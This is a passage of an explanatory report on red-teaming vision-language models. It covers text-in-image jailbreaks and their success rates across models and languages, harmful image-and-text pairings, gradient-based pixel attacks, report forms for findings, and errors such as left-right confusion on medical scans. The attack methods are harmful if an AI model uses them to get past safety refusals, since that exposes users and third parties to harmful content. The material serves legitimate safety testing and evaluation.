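Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time with broad instructions, 16.1% with moderately specific ones and 17.3% with the most specific. For physical harm and loss of autonomy, the success rate fell as the instructions became more specific, but for psychological harm, the most specific instructions had the highest success rate, at 22.7%. The success rate for physical harm fell most on GLM-5.2, the biggest of the five target models, from 13.9% with broad instructions to about 5% with more specific ones. The researchers attribute this drop to the model's strong guard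 against explicit requests about lethal harm.

Attacks succeeded more often with short (18.0%) and long (19.2%) instructions than with medium-length ones (14.9%). Instructions that included examples led to more successful attacks than those without (21.7% against 14.4%), while instructions that defined the harm led to fewer (15.1% against 18.7%). Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, whereas a definition may prompt a refusal.

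The evidence is strongest for specificity, because the researchers varied it deliberately. They did not vary examples or definitions separately from the rest of the text. Only two of the five original sets contained examples, only two contained definitions, and the five differed in many other ways. When a more capable model wrote the attacks, neither effect passed the main statistical test until the researchers removed an adjustment for differences between the five originals. Without that adjustment, it is hard to tell whether the examples and definitions or something else in the same texts made the difference.

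Some of the attacking model's drafts also did not match its instructions. Its first drafts for loss of autonomy included a request to explain climate change and another for a coffee-shop logo. A person would be less likely to make such mistakes, so the instructions that work best for a small model may not work best for a clinician working with scans.

Even so, the simulation gives a good reason to publish the instructions along with the results. Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions typically shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, almost as much as changing the target model, which shifted them by 1.31. If testers report few problems with hate symbols, the model may handle them well, or the instructions may have directed testers' attention elsewhere. Where the full text of the instructions could help an attacker, Feffer and colleagues propose that developers describe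 it using the thirteen features.

In Van Doren and Ford's study, the instructions described several ways to combine pictures and text, but the human testers used them unevenly. Of the 363 image prompts, 211 paired a harmless picture with a harmful typed request, 63 paired a harmful picture with harmless text, and only 89 placed text inside the picture. The average success rate for images therefore reflects typed requests more than text-in-image attacks. A developer worried about one kind of attack should set a minimum number of attempts for it. It could also give some testers broad instructions and others narrow ones, and compare what they find.

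### A report form for image findings

A tester who finds a failure has to describe it well enough for someone else to reproduce it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) compared 12 existing forms for reporting flaws and incidents in AI systems. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, how the person reporting the problem accessed it and from where, since laws differ between countries. Most of the forms asked only for the model's name or left the other details to a free-text box.

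For a finding that involves an image, a form could contain these fields:

| Field | What the tester records |
|---|---|
| Original file | The image exactly as uploaded, not a screenshot or a copy from a chat |
| Size and format | Width and height in pixels, file size and file type |
| Typed text | The full message, with any spelling mistakes, or a note that there was none |
| Conversation history | All earlier messages, images and answers, in order |
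| Model and access | Exact version, product or API, date, time and country |
| Answer | The model's complete reply, or the error message |
| Attempts | How many times the tester tried, and how many times the model failed |
| Severity | A level on a scale that the developer has defined |
| Reason | What is wrong with the answer, who could come to harm and how |

If any of these fields is incomplete, the developer may test something different from what the tester saw. For instance, if the tester sends a screenshot instead of the original file, the picture is usually smaller. The vision encoder then divides it into fewer patches, or each patch covers more letters, and the model may no longer be able to read the words. Staff who try the screenshot could get a harmless answer and close the report. The recorded size and format let them check that they have the right file.

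Staff need the conversation history to repeat an attack when the model's answer depends on something earlier, such as a picture or a role that the tester asked it to play. The last message alone may produce a refusal. Staff also need the exact model version. GPT-4o's testers used a series of checkpoints over about four months, so a report that said only "GPT-4o" could refer to any of them. If the report doesn't say whether the tester used the app or the API, staff may repeat the attack with different filters switched on.

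Staff can use the number of attempts a tester reports to decide how long to keep trying to reproduce a failure. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and each attempt is independent. The chance that five attempts in a row all look safe is $0.9^5$, or about 59%, and staff would need 22 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Staff who know that the tester succeeded twice in twenty tries will therefore keep going after five safe answers.

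A severity rating and the reason for it help staff decide what to investigate first. Van Doren and Ford's scale has five levels, from no harm to severe and possibly irreversible harm, each defined by its consequences. Staff may also need the reason to recognise the failure. An engineer who reproduces a radiologist's finding may not notice that the model has described the scan wrongly unless the report explains what the scan shows.

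Testers are less likely to complete a long form, but the staff who sort the reports want as much detail as possible. The 12 forms that Longpre and colleagues studied had between 7 and 53 fields. Their own design requires six and offers up to 30, showing some questions only when earlier answers make them relevant. They have not yet measured whether this design leads to more reports or faster repairs. In an invited exercise, the testing tool can fill in much of the form, including the file, the conversation, the version and the time. Testers then have to write only what the tool cannot record, mainly how serious the failure is and why. Developers also told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether the tester has already made the flaw public, but only two of the 12 forms included this question.

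Testers should not attach the original file if it may show the sexual abuse of a child. Possessing or sending such an image can be a crime, even when it is evidence. Few of the forms gave guidance on this. Longpre and colleagues start their form by asking about such images. A tester who answers yes cannot submit the report there, and the form directs them to the appropriate authorities instead.

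## Attacks that place text inside an image

A model may refuse a typed request but answer it when the same words appear in an image. This is one of the simplest failures a tester can report, since anyone can upload a picture of text without technical skill. A text-in-image attack of this kind can be a jailbreak or, when a third party plants the text for an AI agent to read, a prompt injection.

### How OpenAI and Microsoft tested for it

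By 2023, people had found many typed prompts that got ChatGPT to ignore its safety training, often through convoluted chains of reasoning. Before releasing GPT-4V, OpenAI turned a large set of these jailbreaks into screenshots to test whether they would work as images, and measured how often the model refused them. It reported that the launch version was significantly better than an early version at refusing forbidden requests. OpenAI credited general safety work, extra safety training data and system-level safeguards, but didn't report how much each contributed. On screenshots of another set of requests that the model should refuse, the model and its refusal system together reached OpenAI's target of refusing 100%.

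OpenAI lists these tests among its own evaluations and cites earlier academic work on jailbreaks that use images. The outside experts' findings appear in a separate part of the system card, where the heading "visual vulnerabilities" covers other problems, such as answers that changed with the order of the uploaded images. The card does not credit outside testers with discovering screenshot jailbreaks.

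Microsoft's evidence also comes from inside the company. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe how its red team tested whether an unnamed vision-language model would help with illegal activities. After trying several techniques, the team found the image input "much more vulnerable to jailbreaks than the text input". The successful attack laid the instructions over an image. The case study is good evidence that the weakness existed in one model, though it gives no success rates or number of attempts. The team blamed insufficient safety training but reports no experiment on the training itself.

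### FigStep's comparison of typed and drawn questions

In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2025) measured the effect across six open-weight models. They had GPT-4 write 500 harmful questions, 50 on each of ten topics that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies restrict. They gave the models each question as typed text and a reworded version as an image of text. They tried each question five times and counted a success if any answer broke the policy. People judged the answers because the researchers considered automatic judges too unreliable.

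Attacks succeeded 44.8% of the time on average when the question was typed, and 82.5% when it was placed in an image. The biggest increase, from 8.2% to 87.0%, was for CogVLM, which handled typed questions badly and tended to reply that the image contained no information. Without CogVLM, the averages are 52.1% and 81.6%, still almost 30 points apart. Another model's rate barely changed, from 83.4% to 85.2%, because it already answered most of the typed questions.

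Besides putting each request in an image, the attack reworded it and added a harmless typed message. To find out which change mattered, Gong and colleagues tested several combinations on 50 questions and three models, again counting a question as a success if any of five attempts worked.

| Form of the request | LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question, typed | 32% | 18% | 10% |
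| Original question in an image | 0% | 26% | 4% |
| Reworded request, all typed | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Reworded request in an image | 92% | 90% | 82% |

The last two rows use the same words, so the large difference between them comes from moving the words into the image. But putting the original question in an image lowered the success rate for two of the three models. A tester who tried only that could wrongly conclude that those two models were safe.

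The effect was smaller on OpenAI's models. The attack raised the success rate from 18% to 34% on GPT-4V and from 28% to 48% on GPT-4o. OpenAI already ran OCR on images, but in the researchers' own trial this defence caught only a minority of the attack images. *Red Teaming GPT-4V* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2024) had also found that GPT-4V was more robust than open models, and that visual jailbreaks were less likely than typed ones to carry over between models.

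### Why refusal may not carry over to images

Many vision-language models start from a language model that has already learned to refuse forbidden requests when they are typed. Developers then train the model on images paired with text, so that it can use the vectors produced from a picture. This training rewards accurate descriptions and answers. If it includes few forbidden requests in images, the model can learn to read such requests without learning to refuse them. Gong and colleagues describe the image vectors as aligned with text in meaning but not in safety.

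MiniGPT-4 is a fairly clean test of this idea because its developers trained only the connector and left the language model unchanged. In the version built on Meta's Llama 2, typed questions succeeded 23.8% of the time and images succeeded 82.6% of the time. The same language model was much less likely to refuse requests that came through the vision encoder.

Gong and colleagues also compared the vectors that the models computed for harmful and harmless questions. They used t-SNE, which reduces vectors with thousands of numbers to points on a two-dimensional map. The harmful and harmless questions formed separate groups when typed but overlapped when shown as images. This fits the explanation, but t-SNE can distort distances, so groups that overlap on the map may still be separate in the original space.

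*Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) measured the gap between image and text vectors in open models and found that models with a larger gap were more likely to answer harmful requests. *Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) found that successful attacks on the model Qwen2-VL had image vectors less similar to the model's vectors for unsafe concepts than failed attacks did. Both results are correlations. Models with a smaller gap may also have had better safety training, and the failed attacks may have used more obviously dangerous words.

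Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, went further by switching off neurons in ten newer open models. They searched each model for neurons that drive refusal of typed requests and found 88 on average, less than 0.01% of the total. When they switched these off by fixing each at its average value for harmless requests, refusal of typed harmful requests fell by 43 percentage points, averaged over tests with and without images. When they repeated the search with harmful pictures, they found at most nine neurons in any model, and switching those off changed refusal by only about one point. The 43-point average covers quite different cases, because in some models the text neurons affected the standard phrases of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. Even so, the experiment is the strongest evidence that refusal depends mainly on what these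 models learned from text.

Li and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that words in images still bypass the refusal mechanism for text. They gave ten models an image with a neutral typed question asking for the steps of the activity in it. The models refused between 10% and 93% of the time when the image was a harmful picture, and between 62% and 100% when it contained a written harmful request. Every model refused the written request more often than the picture. The researchers conclude that reading the words reactivates the refusal mechanism for text. If so, the safety gap in newer models is wider for pictures of harmful things than for written requests.

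Two other findings complicate the explanation. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) argues that image and text vectors match only partly even in meaning, because pictures and sentences contain different information. That argument applies less clearly to a picture of a sentence, which contains the same words as the typed version. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) found that attaching any image, even a blank one, can change whether a model refuses a request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 12% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, but 63% when a blank image was attached.

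A difference in results between typed and drawn requests may therefore come partly from the presence of an image rather than the placement of the words. In Li and colleagues' tests, adding a blank image raised one model's refusal rate for harmful requests from 86% to 96% and lowered another's from 79% to 72%. A tester can control for this by attaching a blank image to the typed version.

### Other languages and styles of writing

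A model may have seen few forbidden requests in images during training, and even fewer in Slovenian. In *Beyond Words*, Derner and Batistič (2025) machine-translated harmful requests from English into six other languages. In June 2025 they gave the requests to three models, either typed or as a single line of plain print in an image. The table shows the percentage of requests that produced a harmful or inappropriate answer in one attempt, averaged over three samples of 140 requests. The figure for typed requests comes first, followed by the figure for requests in images.

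| Language | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen2-VL 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 → 5 | 11 → 4 | 2 → 3 |
| Spanish | 1 → 10 | 2 → 4 | 1 → 2 |
| French | 1 → 13 | 4 → 8 | 1 → 4 |
| German | 2 → 19 | 5 → 5 | 4 → 7 |
| Czech | 1 → 15 | 4 → 19 | 2 → 22 |
| Slovenian | 2 → 21 | 5 → 22 | 9 → 29 |
| Valencian | 1 → 32 | 3 → 6 | 5 → 16 |

In English, putting the text in an image made little difference to the attack success rate for two models and lowered it for the third. In Czech and Slovenian, it raised the rate for all three by at least 13 percentage points. Poor translations can't easily explain the gap, because the typed and image versions used the same translations. Derner and Batistič attribute the pattern to weaker safety training in languages with less data. That explanation fits most of the results in the table, but German has plenty of data, and the success rate against GPT-4.1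 mini in German still rose from 2% to 19%.

A low attack success rate in an unfamiliar language can also be misleading. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes "safety-by-failure", in which a model seems safe because it does not understand the request. Given Derner and Batistič's Slovenian images, GPT-4.1 mini refused 54% of requests and gave harmful answers to 21%, so at least a quarter of its answers were neither. Some of these may have been safe, helpful replies, and others misunderstandings. All seven languages in their study use the Latin alphabet, so it did not test Arabic, Hindi or Chinese writing.

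The style of the lettering can also affect whether a model refuses. Li and colleagues put harmful requests into images in plain print, handwriting and poster lettering. In one test they typed an unrelated harmless question alongside, so only the image could prompt a refusal. All ten models refused less often with poster lettering than with plain print. Gemma 4 refused 32% of the time with plain print, 22% with handwriting and 14% with poster lettering. These refusals were unnecessary, since the typed question was harmless, but they show how strongly each style triggered refusals. A model may react less to a poster because it reads the letters less well, or because it treats them as part of the scene. Either way, a test that uses only plain print may overestimate how well the model will recognise a harmful request on a sign or poster.

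### How newer models perform

Several newer models refuse plain harmful requests in English about as often when the text is in an image as when it is typed. In *MUSE*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same 200 harmful requests in both forms, with one attempt each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 93% of the typed requests and 96% of the images, Gemini 3 Flash refused 92% and 96%, and Qwen3-Omni refused 97% of both. GPT-4o, a much older model, refused 96% of the typed requests but only 71% of the images. However, this lower refusal rate is not enough to show that the attack worked, because none of GPT-4o's valid answers to the images gave full help, and the refusal count left out empty or unusable replies.

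Harmful requests that include a jailbreak can succeed more often as typed text than as images. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) tested 1,000 such prompts as typed text and as images at twelve font sizes. On GPT-4o, typed prompts succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 8% for images at the most effective size. On Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 47% and 22%. The gap was smaller on Mistral Large 3 (85% and 76%) and a small Qwen3-VL model (49% and 48%). The researchers had turned off the platform's filters for the closed models, so the results reflect the models more than the products built around them.

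About 23% of the prompts contained strings of characters that software had optimised to break models when typed as text. On GPT-4o, these prompts succeeded 76% of the time as text but only 5% of the time in images, which explains much of that model's overall drop. But the success rate of jailbreaks in ordinary language also fell, from 10% to 2%. Van Doren and Ford had also found images less effective than text on GPT-4o, though only a quarter of their images contained the attack's words.

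Ma, Wang and colleagues published broader results in January 2026, in *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8*. They tested five vision-language models on 4,852 ordinary harmful prompts, including memes and sets of several images, and on 8,138 prompts from three collections of ready-made attacks. One of these collections, MM-SafetyBench, includes images with words in them. The table gives safe completion rates, which count harmless answers as well as refusals. The first two columns are averages that give each collection equal weight.

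| Model | Ordinary prompts | All attacks | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 97.2% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3-VL | 83.3% | 78.9% | 89.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5% | 75.4% | 90.4% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 72.0% | 58.7% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 68.0% | 68.3% | 85.3% |

Ma and colleagues write in their abstract that all the models degrade substantially under attack, but in these vision-language tests GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast had higher safety scores on attacks than on ordinary prompts. The two sets contain different requests, so the difference in scores doesn't measure the effect of the attacks. The other three models scored lowest on a collection of text and image pairs that AI models had refined over several rounds. Gemini 3 Pro gave safe answers to only 62% of these and Doubao 1.8 to 42%, compared with 99% for GPT-5.2.

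These results don't directly compare typed and drawn requests. All the attacks were fixed in advance and came from published collections, so developers may have trained their models on similar ones. An attacker who changes the request after each answer could do better than the table suggests. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro are no longer their developers' newest models, so the scores describe the situation at the start of 2026.

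Wang and colleagues did test attackers who adapt, by having another AI model rewrite each typed request up to ten times in response to the target's answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave full help with 46% of the requests and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 93%, compared with 2% and 6.5% for single typed requests. The automatic judge overcounted full help, since people agreed with only 58% of those labels in a check, but the increase is too large for that to explain. The researchers also tried two methods that use one long conversation, switching between typed text, images and, where the model accepted them, audio and video. In 24 comparisons, switching never reliably increased success. For these models, persistence helped an attacker much more than moving the words into an image.

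### Why better reading can help or hurt

A model has to read a request before it can answer or refuse it. In Balakrishnan and colleagues' tests, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 1% of the time with the smallest text and 22% at the most effective size. Heavy blurring cut the success rate on Mistral Large 3 from 75% to 27%. The success rates were probably lower because the models couldn't read much of the small or blurred text. The models had not become any better at recognising harm in it.

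Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the same pattern with other ways of disguising text. Larger models can often decode requests written in base64, which represents data as letters and numbers, or in pictures made of typed characters. Smaller models may be unable to decode these requests, and so can't comply with them. The team considers such attacks a waste of time on a model that can't decode them, but the developer will have to test for them again when it releases a more capable version.

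A simplified calculation shows how the two abilities combine. If a model answers every harmful request that it can read and does not refuse, then

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{reads}) \times \bigl(1 - P(\text{refuses} \mid \text{reads})\bigr).$$

Suppose a model can read the requests in 30% of a set of images and refuses half of those it reads. It then gives harmful answers to 15% of the images. If training lets it read 95% of the images but it still refuses only half the requests it reads, that figure rises to about 48%. To bring the figure back to 15%, the model would have to refuse about 84% of the requests it reads.

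Better reading can also make refusal more likely, because a model that processes words in an image more like typed ones can apply what it has learned about typed requests. This would explain why the models in Li and colleagues' study refused written requests in images more often than harmful pictures. Such a model would also carry over the weaknesses of its text training, so a jailbreak that works when typed may work in an image too. The most vulnerable model would be one that reads well enough to follow an instruction in an image but doesn't connect it with the requests it has learned to refuse.

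This distinction helps reconcile two results that seem to conflict. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that attacks worked better when the vector for an image was closer to the vector for the same words as text, while the 2025 study of open models found that models with a larger gap between image and text were less safe. Balakrishnan and colleagues showed each model the same words at different sizes, so the distances they measured probably reflect how legible the text was. The 2025 study compared different models, where a larger gap may mean that less of the text safety training carries over to images.

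Testers can check separately whether the model can read an attack's text by asking it to transcribe harmless text in the same size, style and language. If it can't, a low attack success rate may rise once the developer improves the model's reading.

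## Attacks through picture content, and errors that specialists find

A picture can make a model fail without containing any words. It can supply the missing part of a harmful request, or carry pixel changes too small for a person to notice. Often the model fails without any attack, because it misreads the picture or draws an unfair conclusion from it. These errors made up much of what OpenAI's outside experts reported about GPT-4V.

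### Harmless parts that are harmful together

OpenAI already had a set of typed requests for testing GPT-4 on subjects such as self-harm and violence. To test GPT-4V, it replaced up to two words in each request with pictures, which it called image synonyms. In its example, a photograph of a knife replaces the word "kill". The remaining text and the photograph are each harmless alone, but a model that understands both can reconstruct the request.

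The table shows why it doesn't work to score the text and the picture with separate filters and block a message if either score is too high.

| Typed question | With a photo of sunscreen | With a photo of a knife |
|---|---|---|
| "How do I use this on my brother?" | Harmless | Harmful |
| "Where can I buy this?" | Harmless | Harmless |

To stop the one harmful combination, filters that check the question and the picture separately would have to block either the first question or all photographs of knives, which would turn away people with ordinary requests. Changing how strict the filters are doesn't help, and neither does OCR, since the picture contains no text. The system has to check the question and the picture together.

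OpenAI's substitution method tests only part of this problem. Each example starts as a harmful sentence, so the model can recover a request much like those it learned to refuse as text. A picture can also supply context instead of a missing word, as in the table, but testers have to invent such pairs themselves and may not do so unless the instructions ask for it. For example, Van Doren and Ford's three categories of image prompt did not include pairs in which both parts were harmless. Li and colleagues came closer with a neutral question about a harmful picture, but a filter could have caught those pictures without the question.

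### Altered pixels

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers, and small changes to them slightly change the vectors that reach the language model. An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate which changes make a chosen answer more likely. If $x$ is the picture, $t$ the typed text and $y$ the answer the attacker wants, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\ \log p(y \mid x+\delta,\ t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i.$$

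The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the change to each number small enough that the picture looks the same to a person. The attacker computes a gradient, which shows how a slight change in each number would affect the probability of $y$, then adjusts the picture and repeats. This is harder with typed text, because an attacker can replace one token with another but cannot change a token slightly.

Microsoft's red team (Bullwinkel and colleagues) thinks gradient-based attacks get more attention from researchers than they deserve in practice. It reports that basic techniques often work just as well, and sometimes better. Gradient methods need a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model, which most commercial products do not give. The team also cites a study by Apruzzese and colleagues of 100 web pages that had got past an AI phishing detector. The pages' creators had used simple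 tricks such as cropping, masking or stretching a company's logo.

That study is good evidence about how fraudsters behave, but a phishing detector is a different target from a vision-language model. Microsoft also bases its view on its own operations and does not give a success rate for each method. The argument is strongest for closed models. Anyone can compute gradients on an open-weight model, so a developer that plans to release its weights has more reason to test altered pixels. Attackers could also prepare a picture on an open model and try it on a closed one, although in the 2024 tests of GPT-4V, visual jailbreaks carried over between models less often than typed ones.

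Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute the preference for simple attacks partly to how few resources it takes to jailbreak most models. If developers block the methods that need few resources, more demanding ones may become more attractive. When time for an exercise is limited, it still makes sense to start with the simple attacks, because far more people can carry them out.

### Misread figures and scans

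GPT-4V's testers found that it could follow specialised figures from scientific papers and sometimes assess a claimed discovery sensibly. But when two labels were close together in a diagram, the model occasionally merged them into a term that does not exist. In one case it combined the names of a type of stem cell and a type of cell division. It also missed characters and mathematical symbols, and failed to recognise where things were or what colours meant. A reader from outside the field would have little reason to doubt an invented term in a fluent, confident answer.

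The model misidentified fentanyl, carfentanil and cocaine from drawings of their chemical structures, though it recognised some poisonous mushrooms. It also gave instructions for making a dangerous drug, but they contained errors. Such mistakes make the model less useful to criminals but more dangerous to people checking whether a substance is safe. A tester without training in chemistry might have overestimated the risk of criminal use, because the instructions looked convincing, and missed the risk to people relying on the model for safety information.

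Testers with medical training found that GPT-4V sometimes confused left and right on medical scans, which could lead to treatment on the wrong side of the body. Scans conventionally show the patient as if facing the viewer, so the right side of the image is the patient's left, and the model did not apply this rule reliably. It also gave both correct and incorrect answers to the same question, so a tester who asked only once could have judged it competent. OpenAI concluded that this version was unfit for any medical use.

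The model's answers could also depend on the order of the images. When testers uploaded state flags and asked which state to move to, the model favoured whichever flag came first. A tester without professional knowledge could find this error by trying both orders.

### Judgements about people, hate symbols and disinformation

OpenAI uses the term "ungrounded inference" for a conclusion that neither the picture nor the text supports, such as a guess at a stranger's job. When testers made early versions of GPT-4V choose between several options and explain the choice, the answers frequently contained stereotypes. Open-ended questions also caused problems, as when an early version was asked to advise a woman in a picture and talked about body weight and body positivity. OpenAI then made the model refuse requests for such inferences about people. OpenAI called this approach conservative and hoped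 to allow more answers in low-risk cases later.

Recognizing hate symbols requires knowing how groups use them now. GPT-4V explained the historical meaning of the Templar Cross but missed that hate groups in the United States have adopted it. The model usually refused when a user named a well-known hate group, but it could fail to refuse when the name or symbol was less well known. It sometimes wrote songs or poems praising certain hate figures or groups when given a picture of them without a name. As with image synonyms, the picture replaced the word that would probably have triggered a refusal. A developer can add known symbols to its tests, but the tests will go out of date as groups adopt new ones.

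Testers found that the model could write disinformation to fit a misleading image. Earlier research had found that people are more likely to believe a claim, true or false, when a picture accompanies it. The model was also unreliable at spotting false information in images, and its performance may have depended on how recent and well known the false claim was. OpenAI warned against using it to check facts. It also said that the actual risk from disinformation depends on who uses the output, how widely it spreads and whether other safeguards, such as watermarks, are in place. Testers can therefore show that the model will write a false caption without being able to measure how much harm the caption would do.

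These findings date from 2023, and OpenAI changed the model's behaviour before release in response to some of them. They are useful as a list of things to test but weak evidence of how current models behave.

### Errors without an attacker

Someone who asks for a poem praising a hate group may intend harm, but a patient who uploads a scan or a student who asks about a diagram does not. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when an attacker makes the model produce it, yet most AI safety research assumes an attacker.

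The difference affects how developers test and fix these failures. A filter for forbidden requests should let a legitimate request through, and refusing it may leave the user without help. Checking for disallowed content is not enough, so testers have to know the right answer. Microsoft's team uses language models to judge simple questions, such as whether an answer contains hate speech, but has found them less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine. In several operations, it needed experts to assess content that neither its staff nor a language model could evaluate.

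The blind and low-vision users of Be My Eyes met such errors in everyday life. One reported that GPT-4V had confidently described a menu item that did not exist. These users could not check the description by looking at the menu themselves. By September 2023 the test group had grown to 16,000 people, who requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day. At that volume, an error rate of only 1% would have meant 250 descriptions with serious errors every day.

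Hallucinations and other errors became rarer and less severe during the pilot, but Be My Eyes still told users not to rely on the tool for prescriptions, allergens or crossing the street. Users could also switch to a human volunteer to check an answer.

### Face description as a policy question

The same users also wanted the model to describe faces. A refusal fails a user who wants to know what a relative looks like, but a stranger in the photograph may welcome the protection. Engineers can't settle whether such a refusal is a success or a failure by measuring the model more carefully.

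OpenAI's planned compromise was to describe faces without naming anyone, so a user could learn that a person is smiling, for example, but not who the person is. OpenAI listed some of the questions this left open: whether a model should identify public figures, whether it should infer gender, race or emotions from a picture, and whether blind people should get special consideration for accessibility.

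A developer needs answers to such questions before it can write a filter, collect training examples or set a target refusal rate. Ahmad and colleagues describe answering them as part of OpenAI's normal work after red teaming. If a finding falls outside existing policy, staff decide whether to write a new policy or change the model's intended behaviour. The Be My Eyes case also shows why developers need to hear from the people affected, since an expert looking only for privacy violations could have recorded every refusal as a success.

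### Specialist errors in newer models

Later models still confuse left and right, but some do it much less than others. *Your other Left!* (2025) tested GPT-4o and three open models on the relative positions of structures in medical images, and all four failed. The researchers concluded that the models relied more on knowledge of where organs usually are than on the image. That can mislead a doctor when a patient's anatomy is unusual.

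Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, asked newer models to draw a box around a named organ in a scan. For 56 requests per model that specified a side, such as the left kidney, they counted how often the centre of the box fell in the wrong half of the image. GPT-5.5 never made this mistake, Gemini 2.5 Pro made it 5% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 32% and GPT-5.1 75%. Guessing would be wrong about half the time, so GPT-5.1 was probably reading "left" as the left of the picture, the error GPT-4V's testers described three years earlier.

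GPT-5.5 made no errors in 56 attempts, which is encouraging but compatible with a true error rate of about 5%. A model could also choose the correct half from knowledge of normal anatomy. GPT-5.5 was much worse at finding the exact place. Across 418 requests, only 18% of its boxes overlapped the correct box by at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. Its boxes were least accurate for the smallest targets.

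Some left-right errors on everyday pictures look like default answers. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) found that 64% of the errors its main open-weight models made on a general vision test matched the answer the same model gave to a blank image, but correct answers often matched it too. Errors matched clearly more often than correct answers only for the two Qwen2.5-VL models, and only on left-right questions.

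The order of images still matters. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on brain scans of 90 patients, each given as a series of slices. The models had to tell a tumour that started in the brain from one that had spread there, or answer that they were unsure. Laboratory tests of the tumours had established the correct diagnoses. The researchers then reversed the order of the slices and, in a separate test, removed every slice that showed the tumour or the swelling around it. The table gives results for two types of MRI scan, with contrast-enhanced scans first.

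| Model | Answer changed when the order was reversed | Gave a diagnosis without the tumour slices |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.6%, 14.4% | 26.7%, 10.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.1%, 21.1% | 58.9%, 22.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 7.8%, 16.7% | 31.1%, 1.1% |
| MedGemma 27B | 23.9%, 48.9% | 76.1%, 27.8% |

Reversing the order of the slices does not change the evidence for the diagnosis. MedGemma, the only one of the four models built for medicine, changed its answer most often, so specialising a model for medicine does not guarantee stable answers. The two tumours look alike, so this is a hard case, and the models might change their answers less often on easier diagnoses. The test is easy to repeat with any set of images whose order should not matter.

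The best models have improved quickly at diagnosis in general. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) used 50 difficult cases, on which radiologists were right 83% of the time, trainees 45% and GPT-5, the best model tested, 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported 51% for Google's new model.

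A second version of the exam has 200 cases and scores confidence as well as accuracy. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points, and the best of 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists. Much of the gap in points therefore comes from confident wrong answers, which users are unlikely to recognise.

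Older models can do badly even on common injuries. In a study published in *Emergency Radiology* in October 2026, GPT-5 missed 83 of 170 wrist fractures and reported fractures in 59 of 200 X-rays that had none, according to Arab48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يفشل في امتحان قراءة صور الأشعة* (2026). The researchers gave the model one view of each wrist and no medical history, so it had less information than a doctor would.

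Doctors can still find cases that more recent models get wrong. *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven AI products, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on 32 real cases, all but one with images. An orthopaedic surgeon graded the answers against what had happened to each patient, and 19 other physicians reviewed the grades. The best products passed 8 cases, and all seven failed the same 11. The products often stopped at the first abnormality in an image, or relied more on a misleading patient history than on the scan.

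The doctors chose cases they expected to mislead the models, so the pass rate does not show how often these products fail ordinary patients. One of the researchers also works for FutrBridge, a company that invites AI developers to test their models on the unpublished cases. The study is still a useful example of specialist red teaming, because the doctors knew which details a hurried reader would overlook. It also suggests that asking a second model is a poor check, since most of the products chose the same wrong answer on 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases.

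Some visual skills have improved within months. Callaghan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning*, asked models whether two brain scans lined up, a task on which guessing would score 50%. When the researchers drew the outlines from one scan over the other and gave no examples, GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, scored 50% and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 74%. With one example of each kind, GPT-6 Astra scored 88%, and it reached 97% when the researchers blended the scans together instead. Trained people find this task fairly easy, and it does not involve a diagnosis, but the improvement is large enough that a finding about one model may not apply to its successor.

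High scores on image tests can also be misleading, because models sometimes do well without seeing the images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro about pictures without attaching any. On average, the models confidently described the missing picture more than 60% of the time. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing medical images, its answers leaned heavily towards disease, including heart attacks and skin cancer. A patient whose image fails to upload could therefore receive an alarming diagnosis.

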